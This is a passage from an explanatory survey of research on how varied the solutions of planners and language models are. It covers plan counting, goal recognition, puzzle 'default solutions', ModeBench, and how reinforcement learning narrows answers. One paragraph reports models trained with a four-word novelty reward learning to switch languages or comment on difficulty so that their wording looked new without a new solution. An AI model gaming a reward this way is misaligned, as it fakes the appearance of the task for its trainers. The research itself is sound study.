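Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method always finds them quickly. Deciding whether an action is a facet is therefore about as hard as finding one plan. Counting plans belongs to the class #P, and researchers believe the hardest problems in that class are much harder than NP-complete ones. Speck reports that without the limit on length, finding one plan and finding *k* plans are both PSPACE-complete, so in theory they are equally hard. The class PSPACE includes all of NP.

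Speck, Hecher and colleagues compared Planalyst with two planners that count plans by listing them, using 1,094 competition tasks with a 30-minute limit per task. When they counted only plans up to the best known length, the planner K\* finished 351 tasks and Planalyst 335. When they allowed plans up to 50% longer, Planalyst finished 170 and K\* 112. Counting outperformed listing on tasks with more than about 10 million plans, and some tasks had over 10²¹. These totals treat every ordering as a separate plan, so they are a poor measure of how many strategies a task has.

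The same formula can supply random plans, each with an equal chance of selection. This avoids the bias of any particular planner, but it doesn't give each strategy an equal chance. A plan drawn at random from the van's 62 has only a 1 in 31 chance of being a two-trip plan, because most of the plans on the list contain wasted moves or are reorderings of other plans.

### When one planner supplies the examples

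Many benchmarks use a planner to produce one example solution per task instead of listing every solution. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, studied how this affects tests of *goal recognition*, in which a program watches some of an agent's actions and infers the agent's goal. The standard datasets come from planners that use similar search methods, and they don't include different routes to the same goal. A recogniser may do well on the routes in the dataset and fail on others that are just as good.

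Abdelwahed and colleagues used the symbolic planner SymK to generate five plans for every task in an established dataset. They then deleted some of the actions at random and gave the rest to a well-known recogniser. In one example with lettered blocks, the recogniser had to choose among four possible towers after seeing half of the actions. It identified the right tower from only one of the five plans.

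They call the share of the five versions that a recogniser solves its *Version Coverage Score*, and they report results for different minimum scores. The table shows precision, the share of the goals the recogniser selected that were correct, both with no minimum and when it must solve all five versions.

| Actions shown | Precision, no minimum | Precision, all five required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 13% |
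| 30% | 85% | 35% |
| 50% | 91% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

The results show that a test with one plan per goal can be misleading, because success on one version often didn't carry over to the others. They are weaker evidence about what caused the drop. Some of it comes from requiring success on every version, since a program that solved each version independently 80% of the time would solve all five only 33% of the time. The versions also differed in which actions the researchers had deleted. When the recogniser saw every action, so that only the plans differed, precision fell by just two points. Repeating the random deletions on a single plan would show how much of the drop comes from the deletions alone when the recogniser sees fewer actions.

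Abdelwahed and colleagues also compare their results with the older dataset, on which the recogniser was 85% accurate when it saw 10% of the actions. On the new data, it was 76% accurate at that level if it had to solve all five versions, but 95% accurate with no minimum. The second figure, whose scoring is closer to the old dataset's, suggests that the new plans were not harder on average. The reason to use several plans is the variation between versions of the same task.

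SymK is a single planner, and the top-ranked plans often contain the same steps in a different order. Any five of the van's eight top-ranked plans would each make just one delivery trip.

### Complete for the written task only

A proof that the list is complete applies to the formal task, not to the situation it describes. Suppose the shop has its own van that could collect the parcels, but the person who wrote the task didn't include it. If an agent proposes using the van, the plan checker will reject this as an unknown action. If no agent thinks of the van, the list can't be used to show that anyone missed it. In the notation used earlier, *R* = *S* holds for the formal task, but the real set of strategies may be larger.

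A missing precondition causes the opposite error. If the real van holds only one parcel but the written task omits this limit, every one-trip plan on the list is impossible in practice. A judge relying on the list would then wrongly fault an agent that made two trips for missing a one-trip plan.

One of Speck's reasons for generating many plans is that models are incomplete. He describes a Mars rover whose drone can photograph two sites in either order, and both orders are equally good according to the model. The person in charge may prefer one order for reasons that aren't in the model, and a list with both lets them choose. Facet queries can also reveal some mistakes in the model, for example when an action that its author expected to be useful appears in no plan. But neither method can supply an action that the author left out.

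### Testing language-model agents against a hidden model

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can plan. It uses 50 tasks written in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, but the models see only a description in ordinary English. The tasks cover five areas, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A program checks every action against the PDDL version, so any valid plan can pass.

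The study compared six ways of prompting and three agent designs in 1,800 runs. In the offline condition, the model had to write out a complete plan. GPT-4o did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. In the online condition, an agent acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state, but an impossible action ended the run. GPT-4o again did best, solving 16 of 40. Most failures in both conditions came from actions whose preconditions didn't hold.

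Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent can always match an offline planner in this set-up, because it can request the full task description with four calls, work out the whole plan and then carry it out within its call limit. The environment therefore didn't cause the gap, and the agents had a better option. The proof doesn't show that a model would have taken it under the prompts it received. The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure.

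The four models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers excluded models trained for long reasoning, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar checker but gives models the PDDL files directly. Its tasks include Mystery-Blocksworld, a version of the blocks problem that disguises the meaningful names.

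Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also computed the length of the shortest plan for each solvable task, and 83% of the successful offline plans were that length. But each system attempted each task only once, so the results can't show how many different strategies a model could find.

The other ten tasks had no valid plan, so the correct answer was that the goal was impossible. The systems said so in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%). They wrongly called a solvable task impossible in just 1 of 1,440 runs.

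## Puzzles with every answer known: unreachable or merely unchosen

Complete lists of plans tend to be long and full of reorderings. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using puzzles with at most eight correct answers. A researcher can give a model such a puzzle dozens of times and see which correct answers never appear. The model may be unable to reach those answers, or it may be able to reach them but choose another each time. Wang and colleagues compared the correct answers that people and models choose. Hou and Tang also tested whether models could produce the answers they rarely gave.

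### Five kinds of puzzle

Wang and colleagues used five families of puzzles, each with its own sameness rule.

| Family | Task | When two answers count as different |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Make 24 from four given numbers | The expressions differ by more than a trivial rearrangement |
| Maze | Find a shortest path through a grid | Any step differs |
| Rooks | Place *n* − 1 rooks on an *n* × *n* board with forbidden cells, no two in the same row or column | Any rook is on a different cell |
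| Minesweeper | Name a hidden cell that the clues prove to be safe (or to hold a mine) | The cells differ |
| Sudoku | Name an empty cell where a given digit breaks no rule | The cells differ |

Under these rules, *a* − (*b* − *c*) and *a* − *b* + *c* count as one answer, while a rook placement and its mirror image count as two. The study measures variety in final answers, which is weak evidence of variety in methods, because two Sudoku answers can come from the same reasoning applied to different corners of the grid.

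In the main study, 104 American adults each attempted 100 puzzles, 20 from each family. Another 417 people worked on altered versions. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each received every puzzle 100 times in separate requests. People solved 90.5% of the main puzzles, and the models solved at least 98%. Wang and colleagues then dropped the wrong answers, so their results cover only which correct answer a solver gave.

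### Measuring variety

Their main measure is *normalised entropy*. If a puzzle has *k* correct answers and *p*_*j* is the share of correct responses that gave answer *j*, the measure is

−(Σ_*j* *p*_*j* log₂ *p*_*j*) / log₂ *k*.

It is 0 when every response gives the same answer and 1 when the responses are spread evenly over all *k*.

Suppose a puzzle has four answers, and 100 responses split 70, 10, 10 and 10 among them. The first answer contributes 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) = 0.36 and each of the others contributes 0.1 × log₂(10) = 0.33, for a total of about 1.36. The maximum is log₂ 4 = 2, so the normalised entropy is 0.68. If the split were 99, 1, 0 and 0, the normalised entropy would be 0.04.

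| Family | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People had the highest value in every family, although Gemini came close on arithmetic. GPT's 0.02 on Sudoku means that it named the same cell nearly all 100 times.

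People's answers were less varied on arithmetic and mazes, probably because some correct answers there are easier to find. In mazes, people and all three models preferred paths with few turns. On arithmetic, people strongly favoured expressions that combine the numbers in two pairs, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1).

The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. Wang and colleagues measured this with *total variation distance*, the share of responses that would have to change to turn one distribution into another. The models were 0.32 to 0.38 from one another, and each was 0.45 to 0.54 from the human distribution. Part of the distance between models and people exists only because people spread their answers more widely. But the models were still closer to each other (correlations of 0.66 to 0.73) than to people (0.45 to 0.53) on a second measure, which compares which answers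 are popular, regardless of how concentrated they are.

People could submit up to four answers and learned when one was wrong, while a model had a single attempt. The models were also prompted to give "the first correct answer that comes to mind", which does little to encourage a search for alternatives. Wang and colleagues tried a higher reasoning setting and an instruction to answer as a human participant would, but neither consistently increased variety.

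### Reflecting and highlighting the board

With the separate group of 417 people, Wang and colleagues changed how a puzzle looked without changing its solutions. In one test they reflected Minesweeper and Sudoku boards left to right, top to bottom, or both, then mapped the answers back to the original cells. If a solver's choice didn't depend on the board's orientation, the distance between the answers to the original and reflected boards would be near 0. A distance of 1 means the two sets of answers had nothing in common.

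| Average distance after reflection | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sudoku | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Much of the human distance may be noise. About 100 people saw each version, and two groups of that size choosing at random among six equally likely answers would differ by about 0.13. After correcting for the number of tests, Wang and colleagues found a reliable change in only 6 of 30 human comparisons, but in 28 of 30 for each model.

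A solver that scans a board row by row from the top and reports the first correct cell would behave much as GPT did. It would give the same cell every time on a fixed board, and a different one after a top-to-bottom reflection. A left-to-right reflection would change its answer only if the first row with a correct cell had more than one. Left-to-right reflections affected the models' answers less on average than top-to-bottom ones, though the study didn't test this explanation directly.

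In another test, gold outlines marked half of the correct cells and an equal number of wrong ones. A second version outlined the other half. Without outlines, the cells in the outlined group would account for exactly 50% of correct answers, averaged over the two versions. With outlines, they accounted for 73% of people's correct answers and at least 99% of each model's. Over 99% of the models' responses to the altered puzzles were correct, so the models rarely chose the wrong cells. They seem to have looked at the outlined cells first but still checked them. That may be a sensible reading of the request, because people usually outline a cell to draw attention to it.

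Reflecting a Sudoku board showed that GPT could find at least some of the answers it had missed. With the board in its original orientation, GPT almost always named one cell and appeared unable to find the rest. When the same board was reflected, GPT named a different correct cell, although the reflection added no information about the solution.

### Default solutions

Hou and Tang studied neglected answers more systematically, using four models with public weights: Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They used 72 of the abstract puzzles with five entities and five values, and 48 puzzles from ZebraLogic, a collection of logic problems about who lives in which house. They removed clues from the ZebraLogic puzzles until each had two to four solutions. They gave each puzzle to each model 32 times.

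A model's *default solution* is the correct answer it gives most often. Even a solver that chose at random would usually have one, just as 32 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 16 heads. Hou and Tang therefore compared each default's share with the share the most common answer would reach by chance.

| Puzzles | Default's share of correct answers | Expected from uniform choice |
|---|---|---|
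| Abstract, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Abstract, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| ZebraLogic, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

Different models often had the same default. Any two of the three smaller models agreed on 63–81% of the abstract puzzles (about 30% expected by chance) and on 66–77% of the ZebraLogic puzzles (39% expected by chance).

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known claim that language models give homogeneous answers to open-ended requests. They object that the original work used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, so much of the measured similarity came from answering the same question. Hou and Tang's baseline avoids this objection because it is chance agreement among the correct answers to the same puzzle. Their result doesn't settle the dispute about open-ended writing,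 where nobody has a list of the correct answers.

### Adding facts until one answer remains

A small puzzle shows how Hou and Tang's *cue test* for recoverable solutions works. Ana, Ben and Cara need separate appointments at one, two and three o'clock, and Cara can't come at three. There are four solutions, and each needs only one extra fact to pick it out.

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
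| 1 | 3 | 2 | Ana comes at one |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Ana comes at two |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Ben comes at two |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Ben comes at one |

If a model usually gives the second solution and never the fourth, the tester adds "Ben comes at one" and asks again.

Hou and Tang did this for all 288 solutions of their abstract puzzles. They ranked the solutions by the order in which a simple search would find them. On puzzles with six solutions, the last-ranked solution made up 4–10% of uncued responses. With cues, average success was between 95% and 100% at every rank. On ZebraLogic, average success with cues ranged from 77% to 100%, and the models' success on other solutions was within two percentage points of their success on their defaults. These are averages, so a particular solution on a particular puzzle may still have been hard to reach.

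If a model gives a solution without a cue in 4% of responses on average, that solution will be missing from all 32 responses at least 27% of the time, even though the model can nearly always give it with the right cue.

Preferring one answer also didn't stop models from giving another. Hou and Tang left one of Olmo's earlier answers in the conversation and asked again. This raised the rate at which Olmo repeated that answer by 15 percentage points if it was the model's most probable response and by 33 if it was a sampled alternative. Olmo's success at giving the remaining solutions when cued changed by less than one point.

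### What a successful cue leaves open

The cue makes the puzzle easier by supplying a third of the answer. Once Ben has the one o'clock appointment, Cara must come at two and Ana at three. In the real puzzles, the cue fixed one of the five entities for 197 of the 288 solutions and two or three for the others. A solver that was only good at puzzles with one answer could therefore pass.

Memory research makes a similar distinction between free and cued recall. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* describes a simulated word-list test in which weak items had a 20–30% chance of being recalled spontaneously, but about 80% when half of the stored pattern was given as a cue. In a memory test, however, the experimenter knows the subject encountered the item because it was on the list, whereas a language model given a cue may be working out the solution for the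 first time.

A model can also encode an answer that it fails to produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) compared the factual knowledge encoded in models with what the models expressed. In an extreme case, a model encoded an answer perfectly but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling. That answer is practically unreachable for someone who can only sample the model's answers. Hou and Tang's neglected solutions are different because they appear occasionally without help and almost always with a cue.

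In another experiment, Hou and Tang tested when models settled on an answer. They took each model's written reasoning for 24 puzzles, cut it off at different points and had the model continue it 16 times from each cut. In the median case, the share of continuations that led to the original answer didn't reach 90% until the cut was 40–80% of the way through, depending on the model and the number of solutions. Before that point, other answers were still possible. This counts against the idea that the model fixed its answer at the outset, though it doesn't show that the original response had weighed other answers.

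### A search that stops at the first solution

To explain why a model that can reach several solutions keeps giving the same one, Hou and Tang propose that models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first complete solution.

In the appointment puzzle, one possible search assigns people in name order and tries the earliest time first. It gives Ana one o'clock and Ben two, which leaves three for Cara. She can't come then, so the search backs up, moves Ben to three and gives Cara two. It now has a complete solution and stops.

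Another search starts with whoever has the fewest options. Cara has two possible times and the others have three, so the search assigns Cara one o'clock, then Ana two o'clock and Ben three o'clock. Computer scientists have long used this rule, known as *minimum remaining values*, because handling the most restricted item first tends to expose dead ends early.

Trying the latest time first changes the result of both searches.

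| Who goes first | Earliest time first | Latest time first |
|---|---|---|
| Name order | Ana 1, Ben 3, Cara 2 | Ana 3, Ben 2, Cara 1 |
| Fewest options | Ana 2, Ben 3, Cara 1 | Ana 3, Ben 1, Cara 2 |

Each search returns a different one of the four solutions. A solver that always used the same search would have a default solution on every puzzle and would appear to miss the other three, although it would have found any of them with a different search order.

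Hou and Tang formed this hypothesis on earlier data and fixed their predictions before generating answers to 48 new puzzles. Where the two rules led to different solutions, 42–48% of responses from the three smaller models matched the fewest-options rule and 11–16% matched name order. Across all versions of the new puzzles, the fewest-options rule picked out the default 63–69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess.

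They then tested whether the order of values mattered. They replaced the labels V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, so that models couldn't fall back on counting order, and listed the words in one order or its reverse. Reversing both the list and the order of each entity's exclusions raised the share of responses that gave the solution predicted for the new order by 42 to 49 percentage points. In a follow-up that separated the two changes, reversing the values accounted for 38 to 42 points and reversing the exclusions for 4 to 7. An ordered search would produce this difference because it tries values in the order given but has to check every exclusion, wherever it appears. On ZebraLogic, reversing the values produced a shift of 33 to 41 points.

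The account still only describes the models' outputs. In these puzzles, the entity with the fewest options is also the one mentioned in the most exclusions, as with Cara, so the models may simply start with whoever is mentioned most. Even a mixture of eight search rules explained only half to three-quarters of the answers, and Hou and Tang treated the rest as random choices. On ZebraLogic, the main candidate searches led to the same solution on 41 of the 48 unmodified puzzles, so the defaults there can't show which search the models resemble.

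### Widening the answers without a cue

Unlike a cue, a change in the order of a puzzle gives nothing away about a particular solution. Hou and Tang used random orders to see how many solutions the models would then produce. Their measure is *breadth*, the effective number of solutions in use as a share of all *B* solutions:

breadth = 1 / (*B* Σ_*w* *q*(*w*)²),

where *q*(*w*) is the share of correct responses that gave solution *w*. For the earlier split of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the squares add up to 0.52, so breadth is 1/(4 × 0.52) = 48%, or about 1.9 of the four solutions. The normalised entropy of the same split is 0.68, so breadth and entropy figures aren't directly comparable.

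Randomly relabelling the values and shuffling the facts in each request raised breadth on the abstract puzzles by 28 to 39 percentage points. On puzzles with six solutions, Qwen used about 4.6 of them, up from about 2.5, and the share of its responses that were correct barely changed (98.4% before and 97.0% after). This is better evidence than the cue test that the alternatives were reachable in ordinary problem solving, since the model still had to choose among six solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that every solution was reachable.

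Telling the models to pick a solution uniformly at random changed breadth by at most two points. That fits the search account, because the instruction doesn't change the puzzle's order. Shuffling also helped on ZebraLogic, but the models still returned to their defaults 11 to 13 points more often than Hou and Tang forecast, so something besides the listed order affects the choice there.

### A crowd and a single person

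The human figures in Wang and colleagues' study describe a group, not individuals, because each participant solved a given puzzle only once, while each model solved it 100 times. Suppose 100 people face a puzzle with four answers. If each person would always give the same answer, and 25 people favour each one, the group's normalised entropy is 1, though each person's is 0. If everyone instead chooses at random, both are 1. Collecting one answer per person can't distinguish between these cases.

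The entropy of the pooled answers is the average entropy of one person's answers plus the information gained about the answer by knowing who gave it. Separating the two parts would require repeated answers from the same people to the same puzzle.

The study offers a hint that personal habits affect which answers people give. When people solved two puzzles in a row, their first answer helped predict their second, even if the puzzles were unrelated. Small samples inflate such estimates, but the link was stronger than chance in 19 of 20 tests. A habit such as always starting in the same corner would produce this pattern, but so would a first answer that influenced the second. If habits are the cause, one person's answers vary less than the crowd's.

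People don't always stick to one strategy, however. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes a study by the psychologist Robert Siegler, who found at least eight strategies among five-year-olds doing simple addition. The children favoured different strategies, but every child used more than one, and sometimes a child switched strategies when the same problem came up again.

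A model sampled 100 times is thus closer to one person answering repeatedly than to 100 people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) similarly compares its largest model, a version of Qwen, to one typical person rather than a mixed population, because the model's word associations varied so little over 100 repetitions.

Comparing a crowd of people with a crowd of models is fairer. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models each named one member of a category, such as a fruit. With one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2, against 8.9 for people. The comparison is rough because the human data came from American students who, around 2004, had listed as many examples as they could. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), Murthy, Ullman and Hu measured variation within simulated individuals as well as across a simulated population,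 and none of their models reached human-like diversity. Human populations therefore do seem more varied than model populations, but we don't know how varied one person's answers to Wang and colleagues' puzzles would be.

### When leaving out a solution is an error

Both studies asked for only one solution, so leaving out the others was not an error. Everyone who solved one of Wang and colleagues' puzzles left two to seven other correct answers unmentioned.

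If the user asks for every solution, leaving one out is an error. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2026) introduces MuSoBench, a benchmark of such tasks, and reports that models do poorly on them. It attributes this to overconfidence, meaning that models are too sure that an incomplete set of solutions is complete. Using a default strategy on a task that asks for one answer is not evidence of overconfidence, because the model has no reason to continue after the first solution.

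Narrow defaults can still be a problem when many people rely on the same few models, because each person may get a valid schedule but they will tend to get the same one. Asking for a full list doesn't reliably fix this. When Hou and Tang told models to list every solution and then choose one at random, breadth rose by 20 points for Olmo and 23 for gpt-oss-20b but fell by 10 for Qwen. Olmo's accuracy also dropped by 20 points. Shuffling the puzzle broadened the answers of all three models with little loss of accuracy.

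## ModeBench and judge prompts: when two solutions are the same strategy

It is easy to tell whether two answers to one of Hou and Tang's puzzles are the same, because each answer is an assignment. Most tasks are less clear. Two programs can produce the same output by different methods, and two proofs can share an idea but differ in every line. For such tasks, the number of missed strategies can change from none to more than a dozen depending on the evaluator's rule for when two solutions count as the same. In ModeBench, the benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, a program applies the rule. Other researchers have a person or a language model decide.

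### Five tasks and five rules

ModeBench has five kinds of task, each with its own checking program and rule for when two solutions count as the same strategy. The last column gives the number of modes, or strategies, in its catalogues for the easiest of five difficulty levels.

| Task | What the solver does | Two correct answers are the same mode if | Catalogued modes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
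| Graph | Colours the blank points of a network so that no line joins two points of one colour | every point has the same colour | 4–12 |
| PantryPlan | Picks ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | they use the same ingredients | 8–40 |
| Python | Writes a one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | the functions return the same four factors | 16–1,512 |
| Countdown | Combines given numbers to reach a target | the expressions differ only in the order of the two sides of an addition or multiplication | 2–8 |
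| MathIR | Solves an equation by choosing operations from a menu | the equation goes through the same sequence of forms | 5 |

In Graph and PantryPlan, a different mode is a different answer. In one PantryPlan problem, banana with almonds and banana with sunflower seeds both meet the limits, so they are two modes, but using more banana doesn't create a third.

In Countdown and MathIR, modes are different routes to the same answer. One MathIR problem is *x*/2 − 9 = −1. A solver can add 9 to both sides, giving *x*/2 = 8, and then double both sides. Alternatively, the solver can double first, giving *x* − 18 = −2, and then add 18. Both routes end at *x* = 16, but they are separate modes because their intermediate equations differ.

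The Python rule groups functions by what they return, not by how they work. For the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, a function that finds the smallest factor above 1 returns 2, 2, 7 and 3. A function with different code but the same outputs belongs to the same mode, while one that returns 3 instead of 2 for 18 belongs to a different mode. Excluding 1 and the number itself, 18 has four factors and each of the others has two, so the problem has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes, none of which corresponds to a particular algorithm.

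The default Countdown rule treats 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 as the same mode. Less obviously, it treats (2 × 3) × 4 and 2 × (3 × 4) as different modes, since the only equivalence the paper lists for Countdown is commutative order, and swapping sides cannot turn one expression into the other. An appendix also tests a coarser rule that ignores regrouping in additions and multiplications, which makes the two expressions one mode. That rule would be redundant if the default rule already ignored regrouping.

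The catalogues can be incomplete. For *x*/2 − 9 = −1, the menu allows routes of up to four operations. The catalogue lists five routes, but at least six satisfy the rules printed in the prompt. One of the six, which few people would fault a solver for missing, is to double the equation, add 9, add 18 and then subtract 9.

### Measuring variety separately from accuracy

*Pairwise correct-mode diversity*, or PCMD, is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem, drawn at random from a solver's output, use different modes. If *q*_*c* is the share of correct answers that use mode *c*, the chance that both use *c* is *q*_*c*², so

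PCMD = 1 − Σ_*c* *q*_*c*².

Suppose 80% of a solver's correct answers use one mode and two other modes get 10% each. The squared shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, so PCMD is 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. Dividing 1 by 0.66 gives an effective number of about 1.5 modes. Hou and Tang divide this effective number by the number of solutions to get breadth.

With a small sample, the estimate is the fraction of pairs that don't match. If eight correct answers split 6, 1 and 1, they form 28 pairs, of which 15 match and 13 don't, so the estimate is 13/28, or about 0.46.

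A simple count of the distinct correct answers in a fixed number of attempts rises with accuracy as well as with variety. For example, two solvers might each make eight attempts at a problem with four solutions. One is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over all four. The other is always right but uses one solution 90% of the time and a second 10% of the time. By the formula given earlier for distinct strategies, the inaccurate solver produces 1.35 distinct solutions on average and the accurate one 1.57. But PCMD is 0.75 for the inaccurate solver and 0.18 for the accurate one, because the accurate solver's correct answers are much more repetitive.

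PCMD needs a rule for when two solutions use the same strategy but no reference set, so it measures repetition and can't identify which strategies a solver missed. It also gives little weight to rare modes. A solver that uses a second mode 1% of the time scores about 0.02, while one that never uses it scores 0. The maximum score for a task with *m* modes is 1 − 1/*m*, or 0.5 for two modes and 0.75 for four, so comparisons are safest on the same problems. PCMD is undefined for a problem with fewer than two correct answers, so a weak solver's average may come from a small and unusual set of problems.

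### How training narrows the answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model answers each problem several times, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so a model that produces several different correct answers earns no more than one that repeats a single correct answer.

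d'Aliberti and colleagues trained small models on ModeBench with groups of 16 answers. A mode that a model uses 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of appearing in such a group. When it is absent, training can't reinforce it directly, while the common modes keep gaining. In a simplified mathematical model, the paper shows that a correct mode with even a slight initial lead ends up with all the probability. The reward itself doesn't require this, because any mixture of correct answers would earn full marks. (The simplified model lets the probability of each mode move independently, which isn't true of a real language model.)

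The experiments largely agree with the theory. For Qwen2.5-3B, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five tasks. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so on as few as 22. PCMD, averaged over the tasks where it was measurable, fell by about 99% for the smallest model and by 51–65% for two larger ones. The chance of solving a problem within eight attempts didn't consistently fall, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the whole drop in variety.

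Two other studies found similar narrowing in different settings. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary user requests with a quality score as the only reward. On NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are, the number of distinct answers fell from 5.28 to 2.08. *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) used a non-language task, a choice among 50 options whose values formed three peaks. Standard training concentrated on a single option, although the theoretical optimum in that set-up covers all three peaks. Because the options had different values, this result is a looser parallel to ModeBench, where every correct answer is worth the same.

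This narrowing can be avoided. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct mode a model had found and kept training the model on these examples, weighted equally. Compared with one of the standard training methods, this almost doubled both the smallest model's chance of solving a problem within eight attempts and its effective number of modes.

The sameness rule also limits what such training can preserve. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, which check only the final answer, all correct derivations count as the same mode, so the store holds one example per problem. Adding the store to a training method that already did well on these benchmarks made little difference.

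### Accurate frontier models with few modes

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models without further training, collecting eight answers per problem on the three easiest levels. With minor formatting errors corrected, the models were right 99.1% of the time, but their mean PCMD was 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.570, although it solved only 27.3% of its problems.

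On tasks where all seven models could be compared, PCMD ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 modes. All 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the third-level Graph problems were correct, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem had identical colourings. An even spread over the available colourings would make about 19% of pairs identical.

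The 512-answer test of GPT-5.6 Sol that produced the earlier Python results covered 480 problems in all. The table gives the average number of modes the model found at each of the three levels.

| Task | Modes found in 512 answers | Known modes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 2.53, 2.63, 1.72 | about 6 at the easiest level |
| MathIR | 1.91, 1.00, 0.97 | at least 5 |
| Python | 3.75, 1.44, 1.34 | about 222, 336, 355 |
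| PantryPlan | between 4.88 and 6.91 | about 16–17 |

Going from 256 to 512 answers added 0.6 to 0.7 modes in PantryPlan, at most 0.27 in Graph and almost none in MathIR at the two harder levels.

These counts also depend on the wording of the prompt, which in standard MathIR includes guidance about the order of operations. In a separate test on 16 problems per level, removing this guidance raised the number of modes GPT-5.6 Sol used across eight correct answers by about 0.87 at each of the two harder levels. At those levels, 512 answers to the standard prompt had yielded about one mode in total. The model could therefore use other routes, and some of its apparent fixation came from the wording.

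Different models also tend to settle on different modes. For every pair of the seven models, four answers from each contained 0.12 to 0.27 more modes than eight answers from one of them did on average.

### Rules applied by a judge

A program can compare two colourings or two arithmetic expressions, but not the ideas behind two proofs. Yang and colleagues told models to produce distinct strategies and defined a strategy by its "critical reasoning", the move that turns the problem into one the solver can solve. Under this definition, differences in "algebraic manipulation, computational order, or explanatory detail" don't create a new strategy if the underlying reasoning is the same. The AI coders that labelled the answers had a separate prompt, with instructions to compare each answer's core method or reasoning structure with the human solutions.

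One of the competition problems is to count the eight-cube towers a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A human strategy is to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last, which gives 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260. Another is to count separately the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. GPT-5.4 started with all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour eight positions and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour.

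GPT-5.4's solution shares none of the three subtotals in the second human strategy, but the two were coded as the same family. The notes for that family included an instruction to accept versions that count the unwanted cases and subtract them. The grouping is defensible because both solutions divide the towers into cases by colour. But someone who cares about the steps could reasonably call them different strategies, since a student who knows one calculation may not be able to do the other.

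An evaluator could tell the judge to apply a stricter standard, such as counting two solutions as different if they share an approach but differ in a crucial intermediate step, or if they differ even subtly. Neither instruction defines "crucial" or "subtle", so the judge has to decide. Even with Yang and colleagues' more detailed prompt and worked examples, two AI coders labeled about 15% of outputs differently.

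Li and colleagues instead trained a classifier to make the judgement. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label pairs of solutions as equivalent or not, then trained a smaller model to reproduce those labels. They used the classifier's output as part of the reward when training other models, so a correct solution received a higher reward if it differed from the rest of its group.

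They also tried a rule that needed less computation, which counted sequences of four words not found in the other answers. Models trained with this reward learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, which made the wording more unusual without providing a new solution. Their single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics competitions averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on correctness alone and 26.9% with the classifier. This is good evidence against using wording to decide whether two solutions are the same. It is weaker evidence that the classifier identifies what a mathematician would call different strategies, because its labels came from another language model and higher accuracy doesn't test them directly.

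Pairwise judgements can also be inconsistent. A strategy is a class of solutions, so if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* has to match *c*. A judge who compares two solutions at a time may accept the first two matches and reject the third, especially if each solution differs only slightly from the next. The number of strategies then depends on how the evaluator forms the groups. ModeBench's labels avoid this because two answers with the same label as a third also have the same label as each other.

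### One sum under five rules

A problem from ModeBench shows how much the rules differ. It asks for an expression equal to 18 that uses 3, 6 and 9 once each. Apart from the order of the two sides of an addition or multiplication, there are eight solutions:

- (3 + 6) + 9, (3 + 9) + 6 and (6 + 9) + 3
- (6 × 9) / 3
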